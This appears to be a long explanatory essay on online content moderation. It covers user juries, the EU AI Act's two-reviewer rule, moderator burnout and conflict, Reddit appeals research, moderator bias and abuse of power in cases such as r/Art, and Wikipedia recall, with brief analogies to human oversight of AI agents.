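An overseer of AI agents sometimes has to answer a question of fact, such as whether a folder contains the only copy of somebody's work. Everyone on a review panel can agree on the answer and still be wrong.

### Juries of users

If members dislike how moderators apply a rule, one remedy is to let members judge cases themselves. A user jury, a group of ordinary users who decide whether a post should stay up, provides several opinions without using more of the moderators' time. Fan and Zhang (2020) tested two designs, one with blind voting and one with deliberation. Koshy and colleagues report that users in that study found the juries' decisions more just than an algorithm's.

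An algorithm is a weak comparison, however. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, also compared juries with paid contractors and with panels of experts in fields such as law and journalism. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four decisions about contested posts, on topics such as vaccination and electoral fraud. They randomly chose whether each post had supposedly stayed up or come down, and randomly matched each decision with one of the four kinds of decision-maker. Participants then answered five questions about qualities such as trust and fairness, which gave a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

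Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher on legitimacy than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, although the researchers had predicted that juries would score highest. The other differences were too small to be sure of. Whether participants agreed with the decision had a larger effect: each one-point increase in agreement went with a nearly 1.9-point increase in legitimacy, more than the gap between experts and algorithms. This link is partly built into the score, since one of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, but Pan and colleagues found much the same pattern when they analysed the questions separately.

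In their written answers, 42% of participants supported the idea that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. This is some reason to use a panel for decisions that people are likely to contest, even if the panel is no more accurate than one person. The study doesn't show whether panels are more accurate, because the outcomes were random and no experts had made the decisions for which expert panels scored higher. The study was also about Facebook, and people may feel differently about moderators from their own small community.

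A jury can vote immediately or discuss the case first. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether the same jury would judge similar cases alike. They changed jurors' pseudonyms between rounds so that the jurors would not realise they had deliberated together before. Juries that talked were about as consistent as individuals, partly because majority opinions hardened, and more consistent than juries whose votes were simply pooled. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one juror noticed, but it also makes the votes less independent, so a jury may become more predictable without becoming more accurate.

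On some large platforms, user jurors decide moderation cases without discussing them. Yu (2025) interviewed 15 jurors on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Sina Weibo and concluded that the lack of deliberation limits the system's democratic legitimacy. Civic duty motivated the jurors, but the system also turned moderation partly into entertainment.

### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for one narrow kind of decision, involving remote biometric identification. *Recital 17*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as recognising people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other biological traits with a database. An example is a system that looks for particular faces in a passing crowd. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, and according to guidance from the European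 Commission, neither does a camera at a stadium entrance that people have to step in front of.

Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the AI Act's preamble, in the copy provided by Mishcon de Reya, they may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The preamble adds that automatically recording the two checks in the system's logs can be enough.

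The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where people need it most.

The requirement is also not yet in effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including this one, to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

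This check differs from a majority vote because a single refusal is enough to prevent action. Suppose again that each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. One reviewer would confirm 20% of false matches, while two would both confirm only 4%. But they would also both confirm fewer of the true matches, 64% instead of 80%. Requiring two confirmations therefore makes sense when acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act. It would be a poor rule for removing death threats from a forum, because a threat left up for lack of a second vote could do serious harm.

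The benefit again depends on the reviewers' independence. If the two reviewers share one judgement in half the cases, they wrongly confirm 12% of false matches, three times as many as independent reviewers would. The word "separately" suggests that the lawmakers had independence in mind, but the article does not specify whether the second reviewer may know what the first decided. Both will usually see the same two pictures, after the same software has flagged them as a match.

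The same reasoning applies to some actions by AI agents. A company might require two people to approve the deletion of a customer database, because a mistaken deletion could be permanent, while a mistaken refusal would delay the work by a few hours. It should let one person stop the agent, since a second might be asleep.

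## Why do moderators burn out and quit?

Every extra review takes time, and volunteers can quit whenever they like. One reason they quit is burnout, a lasting state brought on by the demands of a role. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) cites the World Health Organization's definition of burnout as a lack of energy, a growing mental distance from the job, and a feeling of no longer being good at it. The WHO treats burnout as a problem between people and their work, not as a medical condition. A burnt-out moderator may open the queue, see 60 reports and close it again. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention, and it can affect someone who isn't burnt out.

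Moderators who repeatedly see material showing other people's suffering may also develop secondary traumatic stress, which closely resembles post-traumatic stress disorder. They have recurring unwanted mental images, avoid whatever triggers them, and sleep badly. Some reviewers of child abuse material have said that they began to avoid children. Reducing a moderator's workload, an obvious response to burnout, won't necessarily stop the unwanted images.

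Burnout seems to be the main problem among volunteers, and trauma among paid reviewers. A volunteer in a gardening subreddit mostly deals with spam and quarrels, often among people they know, and can take a week off without asking anyone. A contracted reviewer may get the worst material from an entire platform, with little choice of cases and no way to help the people in them. Gonzalez and Matias cite press reports that moderators had to review 900 videos a day on one platform and had 55 seconds for each report on another. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

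In one survey that Gonzalez and Matias summarise, over half of content moderators scored in the range that indicates clinical depression. In a separate study of police staff who dealt with child sexual abuse material, about a quarter did. A high score is a reason to see a clinician, not a diagnosis, and people who are suffering may be more willing to answer such a survey.

The two kinds of harm also overlap. Volunteers read threats and slurs, some aimed at them, and contractors with quotas can burn out too. Without a survey of both groups using the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from what researchers chose to ask each group.

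### Questionnaires designed for nurses and therapists

Researchers don't yet have a good way to measure either problem in moderators. Gonzalez and Matias screened 1,673 papers and reviewed 143 that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations, such as nursing and social work. They picked out 12 that researchers could adapt for people who review content, though most would need substantial changes.

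Burnout is hard to measure in moderators partly because the questionnaires tend to be written for people who have clients. Some include questions about whether patients or clients blame the respondent for their problems, which make little sense to someone who judges hundreds of strangers' posts. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory includes questions about work that are written for people with paid jobs, so they don't suit volunteers.

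Four of the eight items on the Vicarious Trauma Scale concern the nature of the work, such as whether it involves distressing material. If a company halved the number of violent videos its reviewers watched, their scores would probably fall even if they felt no better. The scale is therefore a poor way to test whether reducing exposure helps reviewers.

Language is another problem. Much of this work takes place in countries such as Kenya and India, but for two of the trauma scales, Gonzalez and Matias found only tests in English. They may have missed tests in other languages, because they included only papers published in English and took only the first 150 results for each query.

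According to *The Moderator Experience*, a post on a forum for people who build networks like Mastodon, one in five moderators surveyed the year before reported burnout, and many had nobody to share the load. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on who answered and what they understood by burnout.

### Quarrels with colleagues

Conflicts with fellow moderators seem to be a large part of why volunteer moderators quit. *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Atreja et al., 2024) surveyed moderators of Facebook groups and subreddits, and linked their distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by the leaders of moderation teams, and a lack of time. This distress was in turn related to the reasons people gave for quitting. A summary from the researchers' university, *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study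 suggests* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), adds daily exposure to toxic behaviour as a cause and quotes the researchers comparing moderators to crisis hotline volunteers, who have many of the same troubles.

Gonzalez and Matias report that the researchers measured distress with the Professional Quality of Life Scale. It has ten items each on burnout, secondary traumatic stress and the satisfaction of helping others, and respondents rate how often each applied to them in the past 30 days. That period suits people who are still moderating better than people who left long ago. The published findings also leave out the satisfaction results, which is a pity because people can be proud of work that is harming them, and that pride may keep them doing it for too long.

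There is similar evidence from Wikipedia. For *Volunteer Retention, Burnout and Dropout in Online Voluntary Organizations*, Konieczny (2018) surveyed more than 100 of English Wikipedia's most prolific volunteers and concluded that conflict with other people was a highly significant and understudied reason for leaving or doing less. These volunteers were editors, and probably not all were administrators.

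Surveys like these can't establish whether conflict or exhaustion came first. An exhausted moderator may start arguments that a rested one would avoid, and someone who quit after an argument may blame it for a decision they had been considering for months. Still, researchers working separately on different sites both found conflict important, so the pattern probably isn't unique to one community.

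If conflict is a major cause of burnout, hiring more moderators can add to the problem even as it reduces the workload, because new people bring new opinions about the rules. Growing a team from three to ten raises the number of pairs who could quarrel from three to 45. Conflict needn't grow nearly that fast, since most pairs in a large team rarely deal with each other. But a team lead who recruits seven people to relieve three tired ones should expect to spend some of the saved time settling arguments.

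New recruits may not solve the shortage of time, since a few people often do most of a team's work. They also don't help when the head moderator is causing the distress. On Reddit, the other moderators can't remove a head moderator, so unhappy members of the team may have no better option than to leave.

### Wikipedia's missing recruits

Many moderators experience conflict and stay. In late 2024, 805 of the 1,285 administrators of the English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Indonesian Wikipedias answered a survey. About 96% had experienced conflict with other people, and 69% had experienced abuse or harassment. Yet 87% said they rarely or never thought about quitting, and three-quarters expected to still be administrators in two years.

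Conflict alone can't explain why administrators leave, because it is also very common among those who stay. The kind of conflict may matter more, since a dispute with an angry editor is easier to shrug off than a feud with a colleague. The survey probably makes the job look better than it is, because the unhappiest administrators may already have left or ignored the invitation to take it.

Seven former administrators also gave interviews. Their reasons for leaving included a loss of free time, conflict, and burnout from feeling that duties had crowded out the tasks they enjoyed. One, from French Wikipedia, had spent months worrying about not doing enough and decided it would be irresponsible to stay. The interviews don't cover the worst departures, because they left out people whom Wikipedia had banned and people who had cut all ties with it.

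Even though most administrators seem content, the largest Wikipedias are running short of them. From 2018 to 2025, the number active in an average month fell in 14 of 21 language editions with many administrators. (Across all 284 editions with figures, it rose in about half and stayed the same in a third.) Administrators in those 14 editions didn't start leaving faster, but in ten of them, too few new ones joined to replace those who left.

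Most of the eligible editors who didn't want to be administrators preferred to edit articles or thought the job would take too much time, and about a third worried about conflict. The selection process puts people off too. More than half of the current administrators thought it was too hard to become one, and a former administrator of English Wikipedia called her candidacy "the worst week of my life".

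Preventing burnout is therefore not enough to keep a moderation team at full strength. Burnout and low recruitment probably make each other worse. When few people join, the remaining moderators have more to do, and an overworked team is less appealing to join.

### Making banned users fill in a form

Another way to relieve moderators is to send them fewer cases. Appeals are a good candidate because a banned Reddit user can appeal with a single sentence, after which a moderator may have to read that person's history, ask questions, wait for answers and look up colleagues' notes. Reddit doesn't let moderators refuse to hear appeals.

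In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy in r/pics, a subreddit for photographs with over 29 million members. For four months in 2022, they randomly split banned users who appealed into two groups. One group went through Reddit's usual process. The other had an additional step, in which a bot hid the appeal from the moderators and sent the user a link to a form. Users had to explain their behaviour, say how they might act differently in future, and describe in their own words the rule they had broken. They also had to pick out which of five comments the subreddit should allow.

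Users who completed the form took a median of just under five minutes. The bot then passed their appeals and answers to the moderators, who made all the decisions. The 880 appeals turned out as follows.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
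| Appeals moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals from users who had to fill in the form, and 9% of the toxic ones, yet they granted nearly as many appeals as in the group that didn't have to. Software rated the toxicity of each user's first message, and it sometimes mistook a quoted insult for a new one.

Atreja and colleagues explain this by a selection effect, in which the form discouraged some kinds of people more than others. If it had driven away 70% of users at random, about 70% of those with a winning case would have left too, and moderators would have granted about 14 appeals instead of 42. A user who wants to post photographs again has much more reason to spend five minutes on a form than someone who only wants to insult the moderators, particularly if only a bot will receive the insults.

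To check this, the researchers trained a statistical model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict a user's chance of success from the wording of the first message. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form, and the odds of finishing rose by about 40% for each increase of ten percentage points.

Sincere users may also abandon their appeals. Atreja and colleagues describe those who gave up as insincere or toxic, but their data don't fully support this. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, 259 were not toxic, and failing to finish a form doesn't prove that someone was insincere. In their regression, a user with an even chance of success still had about a one in three chance of giving up. They acknowledge that the form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English, and they collected no demographic data that could show who dropped out.

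The form may still have made some deserving users give up, even though both groups had a similar number of successful appeals. There were so few successes that the form could plausibly have lowered the success rate by as much as 5.5 percentage points, which would halve it, or raised it by as much as 2.5 points. It may also have helped other users win appeals they would otherwise have lost, which would offset the loss of those who gave up. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw from users who had filled in the form, compared with 60% in the other group, and one moderator said that a stated willingness to follow the guidelines was enough to lift a ban.

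The form would probably work less well now than it did in 2022. A chatbot can write a contrite account of somebody's behaviour in seconds, so users with no intention of changing can complete the form almost as easily as they can send an insult. The same problem would arise if a company required its AI agents to justify every request for permission. The justifications might help an overseer decide, but the requirement would filter out few bad requests because an agent can produce a justification so easily.

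It is also unclear how much the form helped the moderators' wellbeing. Atreja and colleagues counted appeals and toxic messages but did not measure burnout or hours of work. The whole team received only about seven appeals a day, 880 in total, though some would have taken a lot of investigating. The moderators did like the system enough to ask that it handle every appeal.

### Breaks, rotation, pay and mediation

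The evidence for other remedies for burnout or trauma seems weaker than this experiment, which is itself only indirect evidence. Reducing exposure makes sense for people who review violent or sexual material, and software can blur images until a reviewer needs to see them. Undoing the harm afterwards looks less promising. In an experiment with more than 300 experienced content moderators, participants judged 200 invented posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures had little effect, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions.

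Rotation, where people take turns at the worst material, is harder to judge. Suppose one reviewer watches 100 disturbing videos a week, and the company divides them among five people. Each person then watches 20, which prevents the harm if it begins only after 30 videos, but harms five people instead of one if a handful is enough. Gonzalez and Matias note that similar work harms people in other helping professions even in small doses, which is a reason to be wary of rotation as a protection against trauma. Rotation makes more sense against burnout because it gives people time off, provided the team has enough members to cover for them.

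Pay would help volunteers who lack time, since they could do less other work. But wages don't protect contracted reviewers from trauma. An employer could also set quotas, and volunteers would lose much of their freedom to stop. Gonzalez and Matias point out that a company that gives volunteers too much support could face legal liability if a court decided that the company should have paid them all along. A platform may therefore have a financial reason not to offer counselling to the volunteers who need it.

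Mediation best fits the reasons moderators give for quitting. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest helping moderators handle conflict with one another, and half of the Wikipedia administrators in the 2024 survey called support in conflicts an essential priority. This shows that moderators want help, but not that mediation works. A mediator could probably help two moderators who disagree about a rule, but a head moderator who can remove anyone who complains has much less reason to cooperate.

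## How do moderators abuse their power, and what restrains them?

A head moderator who can remove anyone who complains can also close a whole community, as happened in November 2025 with r/Art, Reddit's largest art forum, which had about 22 million members.

### How one moderator closed r/Art

The trouble began on r/Art when a member showed interest in a picture by the artist Hayden Clay Williams, and Williams replied that prints were available. A moderator decided that the reply broke the subreddit's rule against self-promotion, removed everything Williams had posted there, banned him permanently and blocked him from contacting the moderators.

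Members protested, and some said the moderators had long punished people too harshly. The subreddit closed, partly reopened and closed again. An automated account belonging to the moderators then announced that the entire team would resign, but the team had made no such decision. The head moderator, who had banned Williams and had since removed every other moderator, was behind the announcement.

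Bennett reported that Reddit's staff had to unlock the subreddit. A new team of volunteers took over and moved to overturn Williams's ban and several others it considered unfair.

Reddit's software lets a team of moderators share five of the six powers that make up oversight authority: writing rules, deciding cases, watching discussions, reversing a colleague's decision and locking a thread. Any colleague with the usual permissions could have lifted Williams's ban in seconds. But the sixth power, appointing and removing moderators, depends on seniority, so the head moderator could remove all the others and none of them could remove the head moderator.

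That power was enough to cancel the rest. r/Art listed a team of moderators, but the others served only as long as the head moderator allowed. If a colleague had lifted the ban, the head moderator could have removed the colleague and banned Williams again. It is unclear whether anyone tried to lift it.

Protests by members sometimes work. 404 Media's *Pissed off fans flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit with AI slop* describes a dispute in r/twinpeaks, a subreddit about a television series, over whether to allow AI-generated art. One moderator twice proposed a ban, and her colleagues outvoted her both times. Then someone on the team posted a statement in favour of labelling such art, without showing it to the others first. Members flooded the subreddit with AI-generated images, and the moderators changed the policy. These members had no more formal power than those of r/Art, but their moderators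 were willing to back down.

### Do moderators remove views they dislike?

Most abuse is probably harder to notice than the closing of a subreddit. A moderator can remove comments by political opponents and cite a rule such as "be civil", which is vague enough to cover almost any argument. A single removal seldom proves bias, so researchers look for patterns across many removals.

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, analysed removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users. They estimated political leanings by analysing language and the connections between people or communities. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. The researchers also compared users who had lost comments with similar users, and found that removals discouraged people from later writing about politics in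 the same subreddit.

With so many users, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so readers can infer little about the strength of the bias from the word "significantly". Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunchly Republican) to 100 (staunchly Democratic). But these scores measure people's politics, and two groups with similar politics could still treat opponents very differently. In a University of Michigan interview (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*), Huang said the bias was not limited to one side.

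The pattern could also arise without any prejudice. People who disagree with most of a community may get into more arguments and break more rules. Other members may also report them more often, which would send more of their comments to the moderation queue. The software may also misjudge people's politics, for example by taking a sarcastic comment at face value.

Shen, Yoder and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, tried to separate moderators' bias from members' bad behaviour. They studied about 350,000 posts written by 3,320 people over nearly ten years in Big Issues Debate, a political discussion group on Ravelry, a site for people who knit, crochet and weave. Most members were liberal, and conservatives often complained about the moderators. The moderators usually crossed out the offending part of a post instead of deleting it, so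 the researchers could still read it.

Members could mark any post "agree" or "disagree". Shen and colleagues classed people as holding minority views if, in most of their debates, their posts received more "disagree" marks than "agree" marks in total. They measured behaviour with a statistical model that sorted sentences into ten kinds by what the writer was doing, such as stating a fact or correcting someone. Three kinds were especially common in posts that moderators had crossed out: personal opinions, outbursts such as "good grief", and challenges to other people's views.

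Among posts with similar amounts of this risky behaviour, the odds of a moderator crossing something out were 5.7 times as high if the writer held minority views. Yet Shen and colleagues call the effect of the bias negligible, because Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.13, below the 0.2 that conventionally counts as small.

The two figures are compatible because the moderators rarely intervened. Suppose they cross out part of 4 in every 1,000 posts by liberals, who are the majority. Odds 5.7 times as high would mean about 22 in every 1,000 posts by conservatives, and Cohen's d would be only about 0.16. A moderator could truthfully say that the team leaves 98% of conservatives' posts alone. But "negligible" seems to understate the difference, because a conservative who posted every day would have about eight posts a year partly crossed out, compared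 with one or two for a liberal who behaved the same way.

It is less clear that the moderators were responsible. They judged posts that members had flagged, and in a mostly liberal group more people have a motive to flag a conservative. Even if the moderators judged every flagged post fairly, they would miss more of the liberals' offences. This fits the most common complaint from users, who mostly accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that others had got away with the same thing. Shen and colleagues could not check whether particular moderators favoured their own side, because moderators did not sign their decisions.

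An experiment can rule out uneven flagging, because the researchers choose which comments people judge. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes three studies, led by the social psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which online workers helped delete inappropriate comments from a blog. The researchers had invented the blog and written the comments. Participants who strongly identified with a political cause deleted almost 30% of the comments that opposed their views and about 16% of those they agreed with. Participants who identified weakly with the cause deleted about 20% of both. The gap appeared whether or not the opposing comments used offensive language.

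So some people judge their opponents more harshly even when nobody else has selected the cases. But the participants weren't moderators and had hardly any rules to apply. Experienced moderators with a detailed rulebook might do better, or they might be the kind of people who identify strongly with a cause.

### Criticism of the moderators

Moderators have an even more direct interest in comments about themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) examined comments posted in 97 subreddits in 2016 and early 2017. In 34% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80% of the comments containing the word "mod".

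The true removal rate was much lower than 80%. Kim and colleagues built their sample so that half of its comments had been removed, while moderators remove about 5% of comments on Reddit as a whole. A removal rate of 80% in the sample means four comments were removed for every one that stayed up. On Reddit, comments that stay up are 19 times as common as removed ones, so the ratio would be about four removed to 19 that stayed up, which is a removal rate of about 17%.

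A rate of 17% is still more than three times the average. Some of the removed comments were surely abusive, and others may have been off-topic complaints that the moderators would have removed whatever their subject. But Kim and colleagues also trained a program for each of 60 subreddits to imitate its moderators' past removals, and tested the programs on 50 invented comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Sixteen of the programs marked all 50 for removal. Kim and colleagues caution that the invented comments may have been unnatural input for the programs. Still, software trained on a team's past decisions could remove even friendly remarks about the team.

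### Founders' power and the option of leaving

Members who complain about a moderator are often told to start their own community. In *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* (2021), the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that the software behind most online communities leaves them with few other options. When someone creates a subreddit, a Facebook group or a mailing list, the software typically gives that person control over everything in it, including who else may have any control. It sets no terms of office and gives members no way to vote the founder out, an arrangement Schneider calls "implicit feudalism".

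A community can still hold elections, as some subreddits do, but the result counts only if the founder chooses to honour it. The main check on a bad founder is therefore competition from other communities. Schneider attributes this to the software's design, which people could change.

There are good reasons to give founders a lot of power. If every account in a small support group had a vote, trolls could join in large numbers, outvote the real members and take control. A founder who has spent years building a community also has some claim to decide what it is for.

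Competition restrains moderators well enough in small groups. Ten friends who dislike the owner of a group chat can open another one the same afternoon. But members who left r/Art could not take its name, archive or the rest of its 22 million members with them. A rival forum would have started almost empty, and few artists would want to move until most of their audience had. On Mastodon, people can bring their followers to a different server, which makes leaving easier, but their old posts stay behind.

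When members leave, an abusive moderator can even become more secure, because those who object most are the most likely to go and those who remain are more content on average. Anyone who judged the moderator by members' opinions would then see an improvement.

### Public logs

Publishing a log of moderators' actions would help members notice bias, but by default only a subreddit's moderators can see its log. Weld and colleagues point out that researchers need each community's permission to study moderators' actions on Reddit, whereas Wikipedia is one of the few places where such data are open. Some subreddits publish their logs voluntarily, including the 24 that Alipour and colleagues studied, but teams with something to hide are presumably the least likely to do so.

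Huang suggested to Godfrey that platforms should notify users when moderators remove their comments, and should also publish the number of removals. The notices would help because people often don't realise that a comment has been removed. Total figures would be much less useful against political bias, because a subreddit that removes 5% of all comments might be removing 5% from each side, or 1% from one side and 9% from the other.

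Big Issues Debate revealed more about its moderation than most public logs do. Its members could usually read both the crossed-out text and the moderators' reason for crossing it out. Many still believed the moderators were biased, and some cited the visible decisions as evidence that others had got away with worse.

A public log restrains a moderator when someone who reads it can act on what they find, so a log would not have been enough in r/Art either. Members already knew about Williams's ban and protested loudly, but they had no power to reverse it. The head moderator's colleagues had that power formally but not in practice.

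### Appeals to somebody else

On Reddit, people appeal a ban to the moderators of the subreddit that banned them. This went badly on r/Art in December 2022, three years before the subreddit closed. VICE's *I Don’t Believe You* reports that moderators removed a picture by the digital artist Ben Moran and banned Moran under the subreddit's rule against AI-generated art. Moran denied using AI and offered evidence. A moderator replied, "I don't believe you", advised Moran to find a different style, and then blocked further messages.

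The moderators had reason not to admit a mistake, especially once the case drew public attention. They said that reversing their decision would let "online trolls" dictate to the community. A reviewer from outside the team would have had less pride at stake and could have looked at Moran's working files.

In 2025, a new team of moderators reviewed r/Art's old bans and decided that a number of them were unfair. This suggests that the outcome of an appeal can depend heavily on who hears it. However, the new moderators had strong reason to be lenient after the outcry, so some of those bans may have been justified.

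On English Wikipedia, an administrator who blocks someone normally leaves the appeal to a different administrator. This takes less work than having several people judge every case, because most blocked users don't have a plausible appeal. It works less well if the reviewers are close colleagues of the blocking administrator and expect their own blocks to be upheld in return.

Members could also hear appeals, as Slashdot's users did when they rated one another's moderation. Shen and colleagues warn that people with unpopular opinions would then be appealing to the majority that dislikes them. They suggest that an independent panel might protect these people better, as long as its members know their own biases.

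Even an ideal appeals panel would correct only wrongful punishments, because users appeal when moderators remove their posts but not when moderators are too lenient with them. The main complaint in Big Issues Debate was about rule-breaking posts that stayed up, and a panel that hears only appeals from punished users would never see those.

### Electing and recalling administrators

Wikipedia's administrators get their powers through a vote, but a vote held only once is a weak restraint because an administrator can change in ten years. For most of English Wikipedia's history, administrators kept their powers until they resigned, became inactive or lost them through the Arbitration Committee.

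In late 2024, English Wikipedia's editors added a procedure for recalling administrators. If 25 editors sign a petition within 30 days, the administrator must face a new vote to keep their powers. Each signer needs an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, which makes it difficult to fill a petition with fake accounts. In the new vote, the administrator needs a smaller share of support than a new candidate does.

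A similar rule would have let r/Art's members vote on their head moderator without waiting for the company to intervene. But 25 people is few on a site with many thousands of active editors. An administrator who spends years settling bitter disputes could easily make that many enemies while treating everyone fairly. The second vote gives such a person a chance to keep the role, but it also puts their whole record through another public examination.

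The prospect of recall may therefore discourage candidates, and English Wikipedia already has too few. But editors might also be more willing to elect someone they could later remove. It is too early to know which effect is larger, or whether recall makes administrators behave better.

Elections and recalls also do little for minorities. If most members of Big Issues Debate could have voted on the moderators, the conservatives would have lost. An elected group can still become entrenched, as researchers have found on wikis that grew large.

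### Reddit's limit on powerful moderators

Some people moderate dozens of subreddits, so a biased or vindictive moderator can affect many communities at once. In September 2025 Reddit announced that it would limit each person to moderating five communities with over 100,000 visitors.

Harding (2025) reported in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* that from 1 December, moderators who had reached the limit could not accept invitations to more communities of that size. Those above it had until 31 March 2026 to comply. They could ask for an exemption, resign, or become advisers, who can see a team's work but can't take any action. After the deadline, Reddit would remove anyone still over the limit from communities, starting with those where they were least active.

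Reddit said that unique communities need unique teams, and that the site needed moderators with more diverse perspectives. A spokesperson denied that the change was a judgement on any particular moderator. The company said the limit would affect only 0.1% of active moderators. Harding estimated this at 600 people, using Reddit's 2023 figure of over 60,000 moderators active on an average day, but 0.1% of 60,000 is 60. The true number may be higher, since many moderators aren't active every day.

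Moderators Harding interviewed feared losing people who were hard to replace. One, who would have to leave several subreddits, predicted that many communities would lose their experts and minority representatives. The worry is reasonable because a volunteer who knows how to configure filters or handle a coordinated attack can be useful to many subreddits. Advisers can still pass on some of that knowledge, but they can't step in during an emergency.

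Another moderator saw the limit as punishment, partly for people who held many subreddits without doing any work and partly for those who had closed their subreddits in protest against Reddit. Both explanations could be true. Someone who controls twenty large subreddits can mistreat twenty communities, and can also put more pressure on Reddit than someone who controls five. Other moderators, including some from r/Conservative, welcomed the limit because they thought a few people had too much influence over the site.

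The limit would not have prevented what happened in r/Art, because it does not change a head moderator's power within each community. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the limit to all users on 3 December, days after r/Art closed, but it was not a response to those events. Bennett notes that the company had already told moderators about it in September.

It is still unclear what the limit has achieved since the deadline passed. One way to find out would be to compare how bans, successful appeals and response times changed in communities that lost a moderator under the rule and in similar ones that didn't. This would be more informative than counting the people who lost positions, because a departing moderator can recommend a friend who makes the same decisions.

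### When the company removes the moderators

Reddit's staff outrank every moderator, so they can restrain even a head moderator, but they have interests of their own. In 2023 Reddit began charging for access to its API (application programming interface), which outside programs use to read the site and act on it. The fees forced most independent Reddit apps to close. In protest, moderators made their subreddits private or stopped people from posting.

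When moderators protested in 2015, the company gave in within hours. This time it declared that closing a subreddit broke its code of conduct for moderators, and it removed some of the people responsible. Techdirt's *Reddit Kicks Out Protesting Mods* reports that the only moderator still listed for r/malefashionadvice was an account that Reddit's employees use. Staff also threatened to remove r/Art's moderators, who reopened the subreddit but for a while allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

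Reddit can take away the communities that its unpaid moderators have built. For many of them, that is probably a more serious threat than losing a small salary would be.

The company is also closing its public API, according to its notices to moderators and developers, quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). Reddit set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps and users that haven't registered or contacted it, and in March 2027 it will end the remaining public access. Developers are supposed to move their apps to Reddit's own platform. By early October, 14,000 apps had registered, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

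Reddit blames automated abuse and scraping, the mass copying of its content by programs, and promises to preserve the tools that moderators depend on. Scraping is a real problem for a company whose archive is valuable to AI developers. But the public API has also helped outsiders scrutinize moderators. The data that Kim and colleagues used came from researchers who recorded comments through the API as people posted them, then checked 24 hours later which ones had gone. After March 2027, anyone who wants to repeat this will probably need Reddit's cooperation, even if they suspect the company itself of removing criticism.

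Reddit used much the same power in r/Art in 2025 as in r/malefashionadvice in 2023. In r/Art, it seems to have corrected an abuse. The dispute was between a moderator and the members, Reddit had no obvious stake in who won, and new volunteers soon took over and reconsidered the bans. The r/malefashionadvice moderators were protesting against Reddit itself, and they had nobody else to appeal to when Reddit decided whether the protest broke its rules and what the penalty should be.

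Still, Reddit had a case for removing protesting moderators in 2023. Many members had never agreed to a shutdown, and the moderators were locking them out with the same controls that r/Art's head moderator later used. A vote of the members, or a decision by someone who worked for neither side, could have shown which protests had the community's support. Reddit had no such procedure, so it removed moderators who may have been abusing their power along with others who were speaking for their communities.

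A company that uses AI agents can face the same difficulty when an overseer keeps halting an agent and a manager wants to take away the overseer's power to do so. The overseer may be careless, or may have noticed a danger that the manager would rather ignore. If the halts are delaying the manager's own project, somebody else should decide whether the overseer keeps that power.

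## What happens to authority as a community grows?

Two friends who run a small forum can agree in conversation on what counts as spam and which of them will deal with it. If the forum grows to a million members, they will have more cases than they can handle, many caused by people who don't know what the friends agreed. They will also need new moderators, who weren't part of that conversation.

### Why growth strains moderation

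Moderators have many more cases to handle when a post becomes popular. *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,306 posts that reached r/popular, a feed that millions of Reddit users browse every day. On average, these posts had 45 times as many comments, 42 times as many removed comments and 70 times as many newcomers as other posts from the same subreddit. Removals rose about as much as comments did, so most of the extra work seems to have come from volume rather than worse behaviour. But overwhelmed moderators may have missed comments they would normally remove, and *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) reports that posts higher on the feed attracted a greater proportion of toxic or removed comments.

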